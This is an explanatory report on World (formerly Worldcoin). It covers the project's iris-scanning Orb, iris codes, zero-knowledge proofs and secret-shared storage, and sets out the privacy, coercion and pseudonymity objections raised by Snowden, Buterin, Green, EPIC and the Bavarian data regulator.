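# Snowden, Buterin and other critics of Worldcoin's iris scans

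## How World's iris scan works and who objected to it

World, called Worldcoin until October 2024, is an identity and cryptocurrency project that photographs people's irises and gives each person a single digital credential, called a World ID. The holder can use it to show a website or app that an account belongs to a real person who has not already signed up. Tools for Humanity, which develops World, also makes the Orb, a sphere the size of a soccer ball that takes the photographs. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, founded the project in 2020 with Max Novendstern, according to *Sam Altman's role 'not expected to change' at eyeball-scanning crypto startup Worldcoin* (Schwartz, 2023). Altman hired Alex Blania, then a physics doctoral student, as chief executive, and Blania is now listed with him as a co-founder.

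People have objected to the scans since the company presented its plan in October 2021. The two best-known critics are Edward Snowden, who disclosed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency in 2013, and Vitalik Buterin, the co-creator of the Ethereum blockchain. Snowden wants nobody to collect this kind of data, while Buterin would like some system of this kind to succeed.

### The problem: bots and duplicates

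Quiroz-Gutierrez (2021) reported in *Crypto project Worldcoin wants to give you coins* that the company intended to give every human on Earth a free share of a new cryptocurrency, and required an iris scan so that nobody could collect twice. The rise of chatbots gave the scan another use. In their launch letter of July 24, 2023, the founders hoped to offer a reliable way of "distinguishing humans from AI online", and described an AI-funded basic income as a more distant possibility (Worldcoin, 2023). Elizabeth Renieris, a privacy expert at Oxford, complained to Fortune that one Altman company was manufacturing a problem and another was selling the solution.

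In Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026), Tiago Sada, the chief product officer of Tools for Humanity, likens World ID to a replacement for the CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The Orb is also meant to stop one person from posing as many. Even a CAPTCHA that no machine could solve would not do this, because one person could solve a hundred and open a hundred accounts. A passport check can catch the duplicates, but it reveals the visitor's legal name to the website.

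Proof of personhood is a method of showing that an account belongs to a real person who holds no other account in the system, ideally without revealing who the person is. In *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?*, Buterin (2023) reduced it to a test of whether a system can keep a public list of cryptographic keys to which each human can add only one key and a bot can add none.

Buterin wants such a list because of the problems caused by fake and purchased accounts, and his reasons have little to do with chatbots. A rich participant in an online vote can buy accounts and outvote everyone else, and he counts likes on social media posts as a small kind of voting. A service under attack from fake users can charge for entry, but a price high enough to keep attackers out may also keep out people with low incomes. Most large services now rely on credit cards or government documents,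 which Buterin thinks gives up too much privacy and leaves governments free to abuse the system.

An operator can fill the list in two main ways. With social-graph verification, people already on the list vouch for newcomers. If four verified users attest that Emily is human, she probably is. Biometric systems instead measure something about Emily's body or behavior. Several small projects had tried one or both methods before Worldcoin. BrightID holds video calls in which participants verify each other, and Proof of Humanity requires applicants to submit a video of themselves, pay a deposit and have an existing user vouch for them. Worldcoin was unusual in building its own scanner.

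### Registering at an Orb

When a new user installs the project's app, it creates a pair of keys. The private key is a long secret number that stays on the phone. The public key is a matching number that the user can show to anyone, because nobody can feasibly work out the private key from it.

She then goes to an Orb in person, looks into its camera and holds up a QR code, generated by her app, that contains her public key. The Orb photographs her face and eyes, and uses sensors and machine-learning software to check that the subject is a live person rather than a picture or model. It also computes an iris code, a string of bits designed so that two scans of the same eye give similar strings. Early reports call this an "iris hash." Worldcoin once used a version of that name too, but later removed most references to hashes from its website, as Molly White observed in Citation Needed's *Worldcoin*.

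The system then checks for duplicates by comparing Maria's code with the codes of everyone who registered before her, which a single Orb can't do alone. WorldDAO's *Biometric Uniqueness Service*, a copy of an earlier white paper, describes a server run by Tools for Humanity that made this comparison. The company has since moved to secure multi-party computation, in which several parties compute on data split among them so that no single party sees the data. Tools for Humanity's *Biometric Data Retention Policy* (2026) describes this step as anonymizing the code. If no earlier code is close enough to hers, the system accepts her public key and she has a World ID.

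Maria's phone made her keys before she reached the Orb, and the scan only determines whether her key may join the list. Because the keys are not derived from her iris, a thief with a perfect photograph of it could not use it to sign in as her. But the system depends on the scan being genuine, since no later step will catch an Orb's approval of a person who does not exist. WorldDAO's *Worldcoin Protocol*, another part of that white paper, describes the Orb as "the only trusted component in the system" for Orb verification.

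Until April 2026, each World ID was tied to one device. The fourth version of the protocol replaced this with an account that works across several devices and lets users change their keys and recover access, according to Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations*. Users can also now get a lower grade of verification from a selfie or a government document, without using an Orb. The objections in this report concern the Orb.

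### Using the ID without showing the key

If Maria signed in everywhere with her public key, every site would receive the same key, and anyone who compared the sites' records could track her across them. Anyone who knew which key she had shown at the Orb could link all of that activity to her. World avoids this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It is a little like Maria convincing a doorman that she owns the key to one of 18 million padlocks on a wall without him finding out which one.

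*Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?* (Buterin, 2025) describes a simplified version of the mechanism, which uses a hash function, H. H turns any input into a fixed-length string, and nobody can feasibly recover the input from that string.

1. Maria's phone holds a secret, s. A public registry holds H(s), along with one such entry for every other registered person. H(s) does the job of the public key.
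2. When she joins a forum, her app computes H(s, forum) and hands it over as her user number there.
3. The app also sends a zero-knowledge proof that this user number comes from the same secret as one of the entries in the registry.
4. The forum's software checks the proof. It learns that the number belongs to somebody on the list, and nothing about which entry is hers.

If Maria tries to open a second account on the forum, her app can only produce the same number, so the forum can turn her away. If she joins a dating site, her app computes H(s, dating site) instead. The result has no visible relation to the first number, so the two companies cannot tell from these numbers that they share a customer. World's actual design also mixes in a session number, which lets an app's developer keep separate actions within the app unlinked.

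The white paper describes the strength of this protection as "the size of the whole set", meaning that a given proof could have come from any registered user, provided the private key does not leak. Someone who scanned Maria's eye a second time could learn from the stored codes that she had registered, but Buterin pointed out that the scan would not expose anything she had done with her ID. The proof shows only that somebody holds a registered key, and whoever controls Maria's unlocked phone controls hers.

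### The critics, from 2021 to 2025

Snowden was the first of these critics to object, in an October 23, 2021 post that ForkLog reproduces. He wrote "Don't catalogue eyeballs" and argued that deleting the scans did not solve the problem while Worldcoin kept codes that match future scans.

In March 2022 John Davisson, an attorney at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, told the Indian news site The Quint that neither the company nor its currency should exist, because there was little assurance that the company could protect such sensitive data. EPIC's short notice of the interview, *Start-Up Offering Free Crypto in Exchange for Eye Scans Raises $100 Mn* (2022), quoted in support Buterin's remark to Time that crypto had "a lot of dystopian potential if implemented wrong." In July 2023 Buterin assessed Worldcoin himself, much more favorably than EPIC had.

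Jake Wiener of EPIC and Buterin both responded to Worldcoin on July 24, 2023, the day it launched. Wiener called it "a potential privacy nightmare" (EPIC, 2023). He objected to paying poor people for biometrics they can never change, and to a private company seeking to run a global identity system without democratic consent. Buterin thought storing iris codes was private enough, and worried more that outsiders could not verify that an Orb had no backdoor. He rated biometric systems with specialized hardware "fairly high" on privacy and "fairly low" on how robustly they spread control.

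The cryptographer Matthew Green gave his assessment in August 2023, after reading the documentation and some of the code. He had expected to find something sinister and found fewer warning signs than he anticipated, but he was still suspicious of what the company might one day do with its database.

Buterin returned to the subject on June 28, 2025, after talking with members of World's team and others. This time he assumed that the cryptography worked perfectly and objected to the rule that each person can hold only one identity in a system. In his view, the rule makes it harder to keep a pseudonym and easier for a government or an employer to force someone to reveal everything they do online.

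Buterin's 2023 essay offers a way to sort these objections by what they target. Some concern choices that Worldcoin made and could reverse, such as the license on its code. Others apply to any biometric system. An injury can damage the feature being scanned, and a good enough replica might fool the scanner. Still others apply to proof of personhood in general. People can sell an account that friends vouched for much as they can sell a World ID, and a government can coerce the holder of either.

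The sorting matters because critics often fault Worldcoin for problems that its rivals share or have to a greater degree. Proof of Humanity publishes a video of each member's face, and joining Circles, a network built on vouching, exposes a person's social connections. Buterin considered Worldcoin significantly better on privacy than such systems. But neither of these rivals requires users to trust the manufacturer of a scanner. That concern does not fit neatly into one category, since another company could build a different device with different weaknesses.

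Snowden objects mostly to biometrics as such. EPIC objects to the payments, which Worldcoin could stop, but its objection to the mass collection of irises would still apply if it did. Green has doubts about this company and how it will behave in the future. Buterin's 2025 argument has little to do with irises, since he applies it equally to an ID based on a passport chip. He exempts vouching networks that let a person build up more than one identity.

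### Size and funding in 2026

PYMNTS's *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions* (2026) reports that more than 18 million people had verified themselves with World by July 24, 2026. The figure comes from the World Foundation, the non-profit steward of the protocol. Buterin's essay put the number at just over 10 million in June 2025. Sada had already put it at 18 million in April 2026, according to Biometric Update's *World targets central IDV, AI agent management role with selfie biometrics*, so growth may have slowed since the spring. He also said that users had used their credentials 150 million times. The foundation reported 475 million proofs in July, a jump so large that the two numbers may not count the same thing.

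World originally aimed to reach a billion people and has reached less than 2 percent of that goal. Tools for Humanity began laying off staff in June, according to *Layoffs Reportedly Hit Sam Altman's Creepy Eyeball-Scanning Startup* (Gil, 2026).

The project has continued to raise money, largely by selling its token, WLD. A sale in May 2025 brought in $135 million. In July 2026 the foundation raised another $52.5 million from investors who agreed not to sell their tokens for a year. The investment firm Pantera Capital led the first round of those purchases. By October 2026 the token had lost about 95 percent of its peak value, according to *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026), an article on World's new push to sign up office workers. The foundation wants the protocol to eventually pay for itself through fees charged to the apps that use it.

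## Snowden's objection: a stored code that matches future scans

In response to a post by Altman, Snowden pointed out that the stored codes would match future scans and complained that Worldcoin seemed to be building a global database of the codes for the sake of "fairness" (ForkLog, *Snowden criticises Worldcoin concept*, 2021).

Altman replied that Worldcoin protected privacy better than the centralized services people already use. According to AMBCrypto's *‘Don’t catalogue eyeballs’ is Snowden’s response to Worldcoin*, he said that the most anyone could learn was whether a person had signed up, because the hash was "cryptographically decoupled" from the user's wallet and transactions. Snowden called the privacy techniques "clever and appreciated", but insisted that someone could still misuse the biometric data. He agreed that existing payment companies were terrible for privacy, but he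 thought that people wanted to get rid of middlemen and that Worldcoin was adding one.

Snowden said he was not addressing Altman in particular, and argued that nobody should use biometrics for identity or security, because "the human body is not a ticket-punch" (quoted in CoinDesk's *Why Everyone Is Mad at Sam Altman’s Worldcoin*, 2021). The zero-knowledge proof, the best of the "clever" techniques, doesn't resolve his objection. It hides which registered person is using a World ID, but the operator still has to keep data that will match a new scan of that person's eye.

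His argument has five steps:

1. Deleting the images leaves the codes.
2. The codes must match later scans of the same eye, or they could not catch duplicates.
3. So anyone who has the codes and a fresh scan of a person can recognize that person.
4. Nobody can replace an iris.
5. So nobody should build such a catalogue.

Snowden left the fourth step implicit. EPIC stated it in 2023, warning that a company might misuse "unchangeable biometrics" or lose them to thieves.

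### Why an iris code is not an ordinary hash

Websites often store a hash of each user's password. With an ordinary hash function, such as SHA-256, changing one letter of the input gives a completely different output. This suits passwords, because the user types the same thing each time. But no two photographs of an eye are identical, because the light changes or the eyelid droops a little. If the Orb used SHA-256, the hash of a person's second scan would not match the hash of their first, and they could register every day.

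The Orb uses a modified version of the Daugman algorithm, a standard method that Bavaria's data protection regulator describes in its decision on Worldcoin (BayLDA (2025)). A filter turns the image into complex numbers, which are points on a plane, and the software records only which quarter of the plane each point falls in. This deliberately discards a lot of detail. A slightly different photograph moves the points a little, but most stay in the same quarter, so most of the code's bits stay the same. To compare two codes, the system counts the positions where they differ, a number known as the Hamming distance.

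Suppose, using invented numbers, that each code has 1,000 bits and that the system treats any two codes that differ in fewer than 350 bits as coming from the same eye.

| Codes compared | Bits that differ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Maria in May, Maria in June | about 200 | same eye |
| Maria, a stranger | about 500 | different eyes |

Strangers' codes differ in about half the positions, just as two people tossing coins disagree about half the time. If the bits were independent coin tosses, two strangers' codes would differ in fewer than 350 positions less than once in 10<sup>20</sup> comparisons. Neighboring bits in a real iris code tend to match, so this happens more often in practice, but strangers' codes still differ enough to pick one person out of millions.

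Snowden's second step is correct and follows from the purpose of the system. In *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?*, Buterin agrees that the system needs some way to check whether a person has already signed up in order to prevent double registration.

### What a match reveals

A match between Maria's eye and the list of codes shows that she has a World ID, but not her name or how she has used the ID. In most places this would be harmless, but a government that had banned World might want to know who has one.

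Altman's claim that nobody could learn anything more is true of the code on its own. But Green concluded on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, that the company's server stored each iris code with the user's public key, and possibly with a phone number or email address if the user had provided one. Anyone with the whole database could then use a scan of Maria's eye to find her public key, and perhaps her phone number.

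Altman's claim about transactions was better supported. The server did not receive Maria's wallet address, and the zero-knowledge proof hid which key had claimed the free tokens. Green considered this part of the system well designed, but pointed out that such systems are easy to get wrong. If a key appears on the blockchain shortly before a wallet claims its tokens, an observer can guess that the key and wallet belong to the same person. The company's server logs might reveal more.

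Buterin conceded that an iris code might reveal a person's sex, ethnicity or perhaps a medical condition, but he expected it to reveal far less than almost any other mass data collection, including street cameras. He wrote that the privacy of storing the codes "seems sufficient" to him. But Molly White objected in Citation Needed that Worldcoin could deny storing sensitive biometrics only by assuming that a code unique to each person is not sensitive.

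Buterin and Green were describing different databases. Buterin wrote about a public registry of codes, since Worldcoin planned to move them from a central server to a blockchain. Green found that the codes were on a server belonging to Tools for Humanity, and that the company put only the public keys on the blockchain. Anyone who could scan Maria's eye could look her up in a public registry, while a private server would limit this to the company and anyone who hacked it or had the legal power to demand the data. Buterin was willing to accept the more exposed arrangement, but a private database requires more trust in the company, which was what bothered Green.

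### What the company or a thief could do

Snowden's first step assumed that Worldcoin would delete the images, but Green found that it did not always do so. Users could opt in to "data custody", under which the company stored their iris images encrypted, presumably with a key that it held. The stated benefit was that these users would not need a new scan if the company improved its algorithm.

An iris image is more dangerous than a code because whoever holds the image can run any algorithm on it. Michael Will, the head of the Bavarian regulator, said that once someone has a picture of your iris, "you'll never have the possibility to stay anonymous." By August 2024 Worldcoin had paused the option while it developed a new process, according to PYMNTS's *Worldcoin's Iris-Scanning Tech Faces Global Pushback*.

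A thief could also use the codes alone for a very long time. Maria can make a leaked password useless by changing it, but she could not change her eye if Worldcoin leaked her iris code. The company could switch to a new algorithm, but the thief could keep using the old one to compare the stolen codes with new scans.

The Worldcoin Foundation, as the World Foundation was then called, told BayLDA, the Bavarian regulator, that outsiders could not do this. It argued that ordinary photographs lack the necessary detail and that nobody else has an Orb or the company's algorithm. BayLDA replied that a capable attacker could build or acquire both, and that a roughly similar code would be good enough. This seems right, since iris codes are designed to match when they are only roughly similar. BayLDA also believed someone could compute a code from a sharp enough picture on social media. That is more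 doubtful, because iris scanners use infrared light, which brings out patterns in dark eyes that ordinary cameras mostly miss.

How much the leak would hurt Maria depends on what her iris can unlock. In Worldcoin's system it unlocks nothing, since her keys do not come from her eye. Green worried that this might change. People often lose the keys to their cryptocurrency, and a project that wanted a billion users would be under pressure to let them back in with an eye scan. Worldcoin's white paper had mentioned biometrics as a last resort for recovering accounts. To allow this for wallets, the company would have had to change its contracts on the blockchain, which it had not done. If it did, a convincing copy of Maria's iris might be enough to take her money.

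Green could also imagine the company using its database to offer credit to people without government documents, but he could not see why it would first build such a private cryptocurrency. He had begun his review "100% convinced" that Worldcoin was an excuse to build a valuable biometric database for commercial use. By the end, his confidence was down to about 40 percent, though he still would not have let the Orb scan him. He had changed his mind mostly because he could not think of what a malicious company would do with iris codes and a few phone numbers.

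This should reassure people more about the company's 2023 design than about the catalogue itself. An iris lasts a lifetime, and Green worried about uses that the company had not yet adopted.

### Splitting the codes

In 2023, Buterin suggested two improvements for readers who wanted more privacy than he thought necessary. First, if scanning improved so that two scans of the same eye reliably differed in less than 10 percent of their bits, the system could store a string at most a fifth as long. Second, the system could keep the database inside a secure multi-party computation that only Orbs could query, at a limited rate. He warned that this would be complicated to build and that someone would have to govern the parties running it.

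Worldcoin chose multi-party computation, and in May 2024 it split its stored codes into shares and deleted the originals, according to Biometric Update's *Worldcoin open sources multi-party computation system*. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum’s Vitalik Buterin praises Worldcoin’s data privacy focus amid regulatory scrutiny* reports that Buterin had written on X on March 29, 2024, that the project was doing "quite a good job of taking the privacy critiques seriously" and was becoming "more and more data-minimal".

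A simplified version for a single bit uses a clock with ten hours, numbered 0 to 9, so that 7 + 4 = 1. Suppose one bit of Maria's code is 1. A computer picks a random number, say 7, and gives it to party A. It gives 4 to party B, because the two add up to 1 on this clock. If Maria's bit had been 0, party B would have received 3. Each party sees only a random number, so neither can work out the bit by itself.

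The parties can still compare this bit with one from a new scan. Suppose the new bit is also 1. Party A subtracts its share from 1 and gets 4 on the clock. Party B subtracts its share from 0 and gets 6. These add up to 0 on the clock, so the bits do not differ. For a full code, each party first adds up its results across all the positions, using a clock large enough to hold the total. Then they combine the two sums and learn how many bits differ, without reassembling Maria's code.

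The protection depends on the parties staying separate, but in the first version they were closely linked. One was a subsidiary of Tools for Humanity, the other of the foundation, and both used Amazon's cloud. Both companies also received each new user's complete code before replacing it with shares. They could have rebuilt every code in the database by pooling their shares. The foundation said that its contracts forbade this, but BayLDA noted that both companies worked under the foundation's instructions, which the foundation could change. The regulator saw little difference between this arrangement and one company keeping two databases, each managed by a different employee.

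World later fixed much of this. Least Authority's *World* (2024), a security firm's summary of its audit, describes a second version that used three parties. In the 2025 version, the parties are the blockchain company Nethermind, the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, the Korean institute KAIST and a research center at UC Berkeley. Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships* reports that neither Tools for Humanity nor the World Foundation runs any of the computers. Crowdfund Insider's *World ID Privacy and Performance Now Enhanced with AMPC* (2025) reports that the new version also removes the need to submit whole codes and doesn't reveal how many bits differ. If enough parties colluded, they could still reconstruct the codes, but several universities seem much less likely to do this than two affiliated companies.

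### Whether the objection survives

The redesign weakens the third step of Snowden's objection. Someone who steals one party's data now gets random numbers, and can't recognize anyone without other parties' help or data.

It doesn't change the second step, because the parties must still work together to recognize Maria's eye when she returns. Crowdfund Insider gives a top speed of 50 million comparisons per second. At one comparison per person, that would be enough to search all 18 million users in under half a second. Someone could also find out whether Maria has registered without stealing the database, by forcing her to look into an Orb and seeing whether it rejected her as a duplicate.

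BayLDA made a similar argument in its December 2024 decision. The foundation had claimed that neither the codes nor the shares were personal data, because it did not know whose they were. The regulator answered that their whole purpose was to tell one person from everyone else. After the split, the system did more calculations but arrived at the same result. BayLDA therefore considered the shares biometric data and said that the split was at most "pseudonymisation", which someone with the right additional information can reverse.

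BayLDA reprimanded the foundation for storing codes in plain form until May 2024. It also ordered the foundation to erase the codes and shares it had collected through its European operation up to December 13, 2024. The foundation had asked users to consent to the first check of their codes, but had claimed a "legitimate interest" in keeping the codes to compare with those of later users. BayLDA required explicit consent for this storage too, and a way for people to have their data erased.

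In the spring of 2024, Worldcoin let users cancel their World IDs and have their codes deleted after six months, a delay meant to stop them from immediately registering again, according to Biometric Update's *Worldcoin adds privacy protection and age restriction, criticized in LATAM*. The option lasted only from April 2 to May 8, ending before any deletion was due. The foundation told BayLDA that it had since deleted all the codes and that it had no duty to delete the shares.

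Deletion creates a problem for any system of this kind. If a website bans Maria and she can have her code erased, she can register again and return with a new World ID. The foundation argued that going further than its cancellation option could defeat the purpose of the system. The problem is real, but it also supports Snowden's objection, because the catalogue works best when nobody can leave it.

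Damien Kieran, the chief privacy officer of Tools for Humanity, said the decision concerned a time when the project stored iris codes in a database. "We're no longer doing that," he told Euronews (2024). That answers the reprimand but not the order to erase the shares. He has a better case about the current system, which BayLDA did not examine. The regulator said its view might be different if an independent party held some of the shares on its own authority. But it also said the shares would be personal data, whether or not anyone could combine them, as long as the project used them to single people out.

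The company said it would appeal, according to BayLDA's *First results of the “Worldcoin” investigation* (2024), and the orders take effect only when the decision becomes final. No court appears to have published a ruling by early December 2026. In February 2026, Spain's regulator warned Tools for Humanity that its plan to resume scanning in Barcelona could violate EU data protection law, though it did not find a violation, according to PPC Land's *Spain's data regulator warns World's iris scan operator over GDPR risks* (2026).

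## Buterin's objections: the Orb's maker, coercion and one identity per person

In *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?*, Buterin listed four risks of Worldcoin: privacy, accessibility, centralization and security. Privacy troubled him least because he thought the stored codes revealed little. On accessibility, he noted that only a few hundred Orbs existed and thought it would be hard to put one within five kilometers of everyone. The security risks included hacked phones, people forced to register with someone else's key, and 3D-printed "fake people" good enough to fool the scanner. The centralization risk came mostly from the Orb.

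### Trusting the Orb's maker

Outsiders cannot verify that an Orb matches its published design. Buterin warned that the Worldcoin Foundation could therefore insert a backdoor and create as many fake people as it liked, even if all the other software were perfect.

An Orb approves a new user by signing a message about her iris code. A dishonest manufacturer could register a fake user by having the device sign a random string of bits, without scanning an eye, and attaching a key of its own. The duplicate check would probably miss this, because a random string would look like a new person's code. This would harm the websites and voters relying on the list of users, including people who had never used an Orb.

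Tiago Sada of Tools for Humanity says that "everything is open source and auditable", according to Nusca's *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (2026). Experts can search published code for design flaws, but someone being scanned can't use it to check what is inside the Orb in front of them. Buterin expected a fake-person detector to be easier to fool if attackers could study how it works, though a secret detector might contain a backdoor.

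Worldcoin planned to let other organizations make Orbs, with an online body voting on which manufacturers to accept. Buterin warned that one manufacturer might end up dominating anyway. If several shared the market instead, any one of them could flood the list with fake people if it turned malicious or got hacked. Adding manufacturers reduces any one company's control over the system but gives attackers more targets. For example, if each of ten independent manufacturers had a 2 percent chance (an invented figure) of failing this way in a given year, the chance of at least one failure would be about 18 percent.

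The Worldcoin team proposed regular audits, which Buterin compared to international nuclear inspections. Inspectors would check that manufacturers had built the Orbs correctly and that nobody had tampered with them since. Buterin hoped that even very imperfect audits would greatly reduce the number of fake Orbs.

He also wanted World IDs to carry a record of which manufacturer, and ideally which Orb, had issued them. The record could stay on Maria's phone, as long as she could prove what it said on demand. If an Orb turned out bad, the system could stop accepting its IDs. This would limit the damage only after someone noticed the problem, and a patient attacker could avoid notice by adding fake people slowly at a busy location. Removing that Orb would also cancel the IDs of all the real people who had used it.

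### Forced registration

A government could abuse an Orb that worked as designed. It could make citizens look into the camera while holding up a QR code that contained the government's key. The Orb would correctly find a live person who had not registered before, but the government would control that person's ID. A government that did this to millions of people could cast millions of votes in any online poll that relied on World ID. Buterin suggested that officials could hide Orbs in passport booths and secretly register everyone entering the country.

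His main remedy was to let people register again and cancel the earlier ID. According to Worldcoin's *World ID Reset*, World ID 2.0 introduced this option, with a limit of one reset every 14 days. But a government can also scan people again, and if it bans independent Orbs, people may have to go abroad to find one.

The developer of BrightID, the network that verifies people on video calls, raised another problem with resets in a reply to Buterin. If a new scan always cancels the old ID, someone with a good enough copy of Maria's irises can keep taking her account. Otherwise, somebody has to run an "iris court" to decide who the real Maria is. The 14-day limit slows down such a thief, but it also delays Maria in getting her ID back.

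Buterin thought a system could make coercion more difficult and easier to detect, but could not prevent it entirely. It could require each person to speak a set phrase when registering, as Proof of Humanity does, which would make it harder to scan people secretly. The phrase could include a statement that the person knows they can register again. If officials still forced people to register, the project could disable the Orbs they had used and the resulting IDs. The government would then lose the votes attached to those IDs, though its citizens would not get them back.

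### Three ways to check for a person

Buterin compared Worldcoin's approach with social-graph verification and with biometric systems that run on ordinary phones, such as Proof of Humanity. He did not think any existing method was good enough by itself.

| Method | Privacy | Ease of access | Spread of control | Resistance to fake people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social graph | Low | Fairly low | Fairly high | High, when well run |
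| Ordinary device | Fairly low | High | Fairly high | Low |
| Special scanner | Fairly high | Medium | Fairly low | Medium |

Buterin wanted to combine all three approaches. A vouching network that starts with a few hundred friends of its founders may never reach large parts of the world, and its members can't easily spot fraud in communities they know nothing about. A network that starts with tens of millions of people who already have biometric IDs would have members almost everywhere. The system could rely mostly on biometrics at first, then more on vouching as the vouching algorithms improved. He expected checks on ordinary devices to stay useful for perhaps only one or two more years, because fake videos were improving quickly.

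BrightID's developer suspected that Buterin would rather start such a network from Worldcoin than from electronic passports, but agreed that finding the first members was BrightID's main challenge. He had a better answer to Buterin's worry that most people are too lazy to vouch for anyone and will leave the job to a central authority. BrightID was building Aura, a system in which a small number of volunteers do the checking. If 1 percent of 10 billion users took part, and 1 percent of those supervised the rest, the software would need to analyze a network of only a million supervisors.

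He also asked who would hold the people running Orbs to account. In his view, a decentralized system that could do this well would be much like Aura and would probably no longer need biometrics. This is a good challenge to Buterin's plan for policing Orbs, although Aura was still in testing and unproven at anything like that scale.

### The 2025 argument

In his June 2025 essay, Buterin set these problems aside and asked what would happen if the system worked. His argument about pseudonymity, which means acting under a lasting name not publicly tied to one's legal identity or other accounts, runs roughly as follows:

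1. A person's secret produces one user number for each app.
2. Apps will usually allow one account per number.
3. People generally need more than one account to keep a pseudonym separate from their ordinary identity.
4. So if apps widely adopt such IDs, people may have less pseudonymity than they have today.

Suppose Maria, a nurse, posts on a forum under her own name and uses a second account there to complain about staffing at her hospital. Today she may need only another email address to open the second account. If the forum starts requiring a one-per-person ID, both accounts will produce the same user number, and she'll have to give one up. The zero-knowledge proof still prevents the forum from finding her on a dating site, but it doesn't let her use a second name on the forum. Buterin feared a world in which "all of your activity must de-facto be under a single public identity", as quoted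 in Biometric Update's account of his essay.

His second argument is about people who can force Maria to reveal her secret, s. In the simplified design, each user number is H(s, app), so anyone who learns s can compute her number for the forum, the dating site and every other app. If they can also see the apps' user numbers, they can find all her accounts, including old ones. Buterin pointed out that the US government was already starting to require visa applicants to make their social media accounts public, and that employers could easily demand the same of job applicants. Today Maria can show such an employer one account and not mention another, but a one-per-person ID would make this much harder.

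In 2023 he had suggested locking the user's key in secure hardware so that apps could not bypass the zero-knowledge proof. He recognized that a government could get around this by requiring people to use its own app. A border officer could also ask Maria to unlock her phone and open her accounts one by one.

Neither argument depends on how the system checks that Maria is unique, which is why Buterin blames the one-per-person rule rather than biometrics. The objection would largely not apply to a biometric system that let people hold several unlinked identities, but it would apply to some vouching networks. BrightID's volunteers, for example, try to stop anyone from being verified under more than one BrightID, so if BrightID succeeded, Maria would still have only one identity.

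Buterin had thought of much of this by 2023. He described the pessimists' view that powerful institutions would turn any new form of ID against its users, and he understood why they wanted to obstruct all such systems. But he worried that if they succeeded, "one person could always pretend to be ten thousand." He preferred to push for strong privacy, and suggested that an app could let each person create up to five profiles.

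By 2025, the project had split its iris codes among several parties. This improved privacy and made it more reasonable to ask what would happen if the cryptography worked. Buterin had also turned against giving each person a fixed number of identities, because if everyone knows the number is five, an employer can ask for all five.

A fixed allowance also leaves little room for mistakes. Buterin noted that AI tools can link accounts by their wording, posting times and topics, and that 33 bits of information are enough to single out one person in the world. Each bit halves the number of candidates, so 33 bits reduce 8 billion people to about one. If someone connects a pseudonym to Maria's real name, she needs a new one, and after a few such accidents she would have used up her five.

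### What another identity should cost

If people could have unlimited free identities, one person could again outvote everyone else. A flat price would not help much, since the rich could still buy thousands. Buterin's ideal is for N identities to cost N², so that anyone who needed a pseudonym could afford a few, but a large collection would be very expensive.

| Identities | Cost under the N² rule | Cost at a flat price |
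|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

Someone with 10,000 units to spend could buy 10,000 identities at the flat price, but only 100 under the N² rule. The rich would still get more influence, but much less for their money.

The N² rule also helps with a basic income. Suppose people receive a total of 2 units for each identity they hold. Maria's first identity costs 1 and leaves her 1 unit ahead. A second would cost another 3 and bring in only 2, so she would stop at one. At a flat price of 1, every identity would make a profit, so a rich buyer would get as many as possible. Raising the flat price to 2 would remove this profit, but then nobody would gain anything from the income.

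To charge Maria the right price for a third identity, the system needs a way to count the identities she already has. Cryptography could hide the count from the operator, but the system would still need an underlying one-per-person registry. Anyone who obtained Maria's secret could then find all her identities, which is the problem Buterin wanted to avoid.

He therefore settled for an approximation he calls pluralistic identity, in which no single issuer dominates. Maria might get one identity with her passport, another from World and another through friends who vouch for her. The first few would be easy to get, but each further one would tend to take more effort as she ran out of easy sources. Nobody would have a complete list, so an employer could not be sure that she had revealed them all. If an eye injury kept her from using an Orb, she could use another identity.

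Nothing guarantees that the costs would follow anything like N². Buterin admitted in 2023 that a wealthy person could use their many connections to collect many identities in a vouching network. That person might also have two passports and many employees willing to lend their IDs. Maria, who has fewer connections, might get only three identities. Pluralistic identity would protect her pseudonyms better than a one-per-person system, but it could also let powerful people have more pseudonyms than she can.

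It also depends on the issuers continuing to compete. If one ID's market share gets too close to 100 percent, apps can stop accepting the alternatives, and everyone is then bound by its one-per-person rule. Buterin does not object to World as one issuer among many. World has reached only about 0.2 percent of the world's population so far, and Axios reports that it has struggled to persuade ordinary internet users to sign up. But a popular app could cause the same problem for its own users much sooner by accepting only World ID.

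### Whether apps would allow several accounts

The second step of the pseudonymity argument is a prediction, and World's technology does not make it inevitable. Worldcoin's *Anonymous Actions*, a developer guide written before version 4, says an app could choose how many times one person may verify for a given purpose, or set no limit. Worldcoin's *Technical Reference* gives a default limit of one verification.

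A forum could therefore have let Maria create five profiles. If they all used the same action in Worldcoin's system, they would share a user number, so the operator would know they belonged to one person even if other members did not. The forum could avoid this by setting up a separate action for each profile, since the number changes with the action. But most apps would adopt World ID to stop duplicate accounts, so many would probably keep the default.

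The coercion argument is stronger than the one about pseudonymity because it does not depend on what apps choose to do. Even if an app allowed each person five profiles, all five would come from the same secret in the simplified design, and anyone who obtained it could find them all.

World does not appear to have replied publicly to Buterin's 2025 essay. Its closest answer is a redesign released in April 2026. According to Mobile ID World, each verification now creates a single-use token instead of a lasting user number, to prevent websites from tracking people across services. Tools for Humanity's *User Terms And Conditions* also describe what a user reveals as an "action specific, disposable World ID". The redesign strengthens a protection that Buterin had already assumed would work, but it doesn't give users a second identity or stop an employer from asking to see their accounts.

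### Zoom calls and voluntary sign-up

World's latest products make the question about employers less hypothetical. Zoom (2026) announced in April that it would add World ID to video meetings, and the feature became available to all enterprise customers in October. According to a sales deck quoted by Torpey, World offers to put an Orb in a client's office so that "any employee can verify their World ID".

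The software compares the Orb's face image, stored on the user's phone, with a new selfie and frames from the video call. If all three match, a badge appears on the user's video. A check lasts 24 hours by default, and an employer can extend this to 30 days. The software is meant to prevent fraud like the 2024 case in which an employee at the engineering firm Arup transferred $25.6 million after a call where every other participant was a deepfake.

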